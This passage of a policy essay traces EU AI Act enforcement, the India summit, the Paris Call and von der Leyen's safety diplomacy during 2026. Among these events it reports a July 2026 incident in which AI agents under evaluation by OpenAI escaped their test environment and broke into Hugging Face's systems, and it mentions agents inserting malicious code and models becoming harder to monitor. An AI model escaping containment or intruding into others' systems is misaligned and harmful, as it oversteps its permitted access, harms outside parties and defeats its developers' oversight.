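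The objection is right that companies make the first judgement, but the consequences of a poor or missing judgement are different under the Act. In March 2025, a month after the deadline for publishing safety policies, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies that had published one, although 20 had made the Seoul commitments. The latecomers faced no penalty. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the code but kept all its duties under the Act. When a signatory gives the AI Office a weak justification, the Office can demand the underlying documents, test the model and fine the company if it has broken the law.

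Failing to follow the code is not an offence, so the Commission would still have to prove a breach of the Act itself. Until the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, a provider with a poor framework risked little more than it would have under the Seoul commitments, although it knew that enforcement was coming.

### How fast the rules can change

A second common objection is that legislation cannot keep up with AI. Much of the detail, however, lies outside the Act's main articles, and different bodies can change it at different speeds:

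| What changes | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A company's safety framework | The company, which must send the update to the AI Office | At any time, with a review at least every 12 months |
| The code of practice | Experts and companies, in a process that the AI Office organises | No fixed timetable; the first version took about nine months |
| The compute threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting time, then normally three months for objections, extendable to six |
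| The articles of the Act | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Eight months for the Omnibus |

Parts of the code adapt without amendment. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", so their obligations grow as testing improves. The chairs also recommended a full review of the code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

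The compute threshold is a weaker point. The chairs warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, far more than the handful the systemic-risk rules were meant for. The AI Office would then risk spreading its staff across many models that are no longer at the frontier. The chairs urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest their classification, but the threshold was unchanged a year later.

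Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Omnibus, said the deal proved that "politics can move just as quickly as technology", according to the Parliament's announcement. The nudifier ban partly supports her claim, because lawmakers agreed this new prohibition within six months of the proposal. But the most urgent part of the Omnibus was a postponement, which is easier to write than a new safety rule. The EU needed the postponement because the standards for high-risk systems were not ready two years after the Act came into force.

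## Enforcement begins and the EU seeks a global agreement, 2026

India hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More countries and organisations endorsed its declaration than had endorsed any earlier summit's, but it contained less about safety than the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul. Five months later, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, which became the first serious test of both the AI Act and summit diplomacy.

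### The India summit

The declaration has seven themes, from job skills to energy efficiency, and most come with a voluntary project, such as a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the four-page text that the Council of the European Union circulated, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its short passage on security mentions a shared library of testing tools and the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". It leaves out biological weapons, loss of control and thresholds for severe risk, all of which ministers had discussed at Seoul.

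The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, endorsed this text. So did China and France, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026), which counted 88 countries and international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reported a later total of 91, including the EU. Governments had little reason to refuse a declaration that committed them to so little, so the number of endorsements is weak evidence that they agreed about the risks.

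The EU itself hesitated over India's proposal for new governance bodies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, reported that Brussels feared they would duplicate the work of the United Nations. He expected the EU to sign the declaration without backing the new bodies, which the wording made easy because signatories mostly "take note of" the projects and do not promise to join them.

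Henna Virkkunen endorsed the declaration for the EU. Her official statement, in the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), was about attracting Indian technology workers and strengthening European AI. The press release does not mention the AI Act, but she defended the law in an interview for NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*. She said that AI systems that make decisions deeply affecting people's lives must meet strict standards and be tested before they enter the market. The Commission had proposed postponing those rules three months earlier. She told another Indian newspaper that AI governance must move beyond safety debates towards access and real-world impact, according to Telecom Live's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*.

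The EU spoke more about risk in July, when all members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, offered to share the EU's experience as a regulator with other countries. He also said, weeks before the OpenAI incident, that recent developments in advanced AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness", according to the text in EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

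### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) called it the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

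Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The EU had not received a warning through voluntary diplomacy either. In the Seoul commitments, OpenAI had promised to manage severe risks both during development and after release, so the terms of the promise covered what happened. But they did not require OpenAI to report an incident to anyone.

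Under the Act, by contrast, providers must report serious incidents, and OpenAI had signed the code of practice that sets the deadlines. The New York Times found it unclear whether these duties covered a break-in during testing, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026) reported this finding in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules.

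The exemption keeps the EU from regulating laboratory research, most of which never reaches the public. This makes sense for ordinary products, which usually harm people only after a company sells them. But an AI agent that can reach the internet during a test can harm outsiders before there is any product to regulate.

The exemption also has limits. The duty to notify the Commission of a powerful model can arise before its release, and the other duties apply in full to a model already on the EU market. According to Stan, one of the two models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company should have assessed and reduced the risk of such an escape. Even then, the AI Office could not have demanded answers in July, because its powers did not take effect until 2 August.

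### The AI Office's first questions

When the AI Office gained its powers to inspect, restrict and fine, it also opened a channel for complaints from the public, another for complaints from companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel partly addresses Benifei's complaint, because an employee can now tell the office about an incident that the company has not announced.

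The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office called the document a "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thought misleading. It expected providers to have already worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties under Article 55. Before August, Mätzler had found the supervisors very cooperative.

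In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, as the news site Rapporteur reported and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised. Both companies had been involved in safety incidents in the preceding months. A Commission spokesperson said the questions covered:

- how many incidents had happened
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
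- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The question about changed practices partly avoids the exemption for testing. A company that sells advanced models in the EU must manage their risks, and the Commission can examine how it does so without first proving that a particular test was illegal. No summit declaration gives a government a right to such answers. Still, four months after the break-in, the regulator was asking how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the companies' reports had not given it complete information.

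By early December 2026, no fine or formal proceeding against a provider of a general-purpose model had become public. That alone does not show that the Commission was unwilling to act, though critics had other reasons to doubt its willingness. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and a fine requires proof of intent or negligence.

### Doubts about staff and political will

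The AI Office's safety unit is small for its job. Stan counted 36 people just before the powers took effect, and the New York Times reported about 40 two months later. The unit has to check the most capable models in the world, and the Digital Omnibus on AI had just widened the office's duties.

National authorities, which will enforce most of the postponed high-risk rules, were also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, 高 reported. The deadline had been August 2025.

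Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. He also argued that the Commission had neglected the question of who pays when AI causes harm. It had withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025, and other members have since suggested putting liability rules into the Act.

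The most detailed demands came in an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They were joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. According to Uuk, the letter asked the EU to follow its requests for information with every further step the law allows, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, for example about their computing power use and their models' test results. The Act's strictest duties rest largely on what providers declare about themselves, so a regulator that cannot check those declarations has to trust the companies.

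Virkkunen responded to such doubts by saying that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The AI Office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help it test and evaluate models. One adviser will not solve a staff shortage, but cooperation could give the office access to other countries' experts.

The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because doing so could hurt Europe economically and politically if other countries did not follow. If that is right, the EU wants a global agreement partly so that enforcing its own law would do Europe less harm.

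### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 government leaders, heads of AI companies and researchers, in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The meeting produced a declaration known as the Paris Call. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, as listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

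The EU is not on that list, although three of its member states are and it had endorsed the main declaration of every summit since Bletchley. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are also missing. The AI Act still applies to the three companies when they offer models in Europe.

The signatories made promises in three areas:

- **Evaluation:** a common framework for testing advanced models, with results that are not sensitive published in a standard format.
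- **Responsibility:** developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also have mechanisms to shut a model down.
- **Early warning:** governments, researchers and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer protected channels for whistleblowers.

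The shutdown promise is the most relevant to the Hugging Face case. It applies "during training and internal use", where the Act is weakest. However, it covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not help if a model had copied itself to someone else's computers.

The promise on early warning is much weaker. The signatories recognised the value of better incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". At Bletchley three years earlier, von der Leyen had proposed an international alert system, and these governments were still considering whether to create one.

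Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that also backed the open letter, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The text supports that criticism because it sets no deadlines or penalties and assigns nobody to decide whether a signatory has broken its commitments.

The Paris Call partly relies on law, because its signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. This adds little to what the Act already requires in the EU, and a company in a country without binding standards may have nothing to comply with. The declaration would therefore be stronger if more governments passed their own laws.

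### How the EU joined law and diplomacy

Von der Leyen had set out her own approach in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, two months before the Paris Call. She warned that the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer, and said that cases of agents escaping their environment or inserting malicious code were only the tip of the iceberg, according to B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026). In Paris in 2025, by contrast, she had spoken mainly about investment.

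She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place", repeating the comparison she had used at Bletchley. Separately from the Act, the EU would work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on model evaluation, verification, early warning and security, and would also invite the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow development of the most advanced models.

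The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In an essay published four days before the speech, he had urged rival developers to slow down, let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and seek an exemption from American competition law so that they could coordinate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not. Von der Leyen gave no date for her meeting and did not name the companies she would invite.

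*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes several critics of the speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to loosen digital rules. In the same speech, she credited 12 simplification proposals with cutting administrative costs by around €17 billion a year (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026).

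Crider's objection points to a real risk. The Commission can restrict a company's models, so it does not need the company's permission to discuss safety. A regulator that adopts the industry's plan may also become less willing to challenge it. But the Act gives no one the power to set the pace of research, and if slowing down requires competing companies to agree, somebody has to bring them together.

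The EU also supported a more permanent arrangement, an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway led the proposal, and 20 other countries signed it. It was probably the same initiative as the call for stronger human oversight that leaders of more than twenty countries issued on 21 September. France did not sign that call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, so not all of the EU's largest members backed the idea. Canada separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter asked EU leaders to support it.

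The main obstacle was the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Donald Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", and Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation. She replied that people must trust a technology before they will adopt it. In November she said that the EU was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often crossed borders and were likely to happen again.

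### Leadership or an admission of limits

Some observers saw the EU's campaign as leadership. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European technology think tank, said that inviting the companies to discuss their pace signalled that Europe wanted a role in governing the most advanced AI. Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, argued that the EU's approach gives governments the means to manage the risks that developers warn about, and he also wanted the EU to promote coordination abroad. On this view, the EU can bring a working law to negotiations where most participants have only proposals.

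The campaign can also be seen as an admission that European law is not enough. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it has far less control over what an American company does with an unreleased model in an American data centre. The Hugging Face case showed that such a model can cause harm elsewhere. Lemke cautioned that Europe needs enough of its own technical expertise to keep its advantages. Risto Uuk, the newsletter's author, said that Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for dealing with a system that nobody can show is under human control.

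The second view fits the evidence from 2026 better, but it does not mean the law has failed. Von der Leyen had never claimed that binding rules could replace international cooperation. The Act also gives the EU some influence over developers abroad, because they want access to its market. That influence depends on whether companies believe the Commission would restrict a model, which it had not yet done.

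In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. An American law could regulate the laboratories directly, including the tests that the EU's rules mostly exempt. According to Uuk, von der Leyen saw the result as a chance to discuss worldwide rules with American lawmakers but did not expect quick results.
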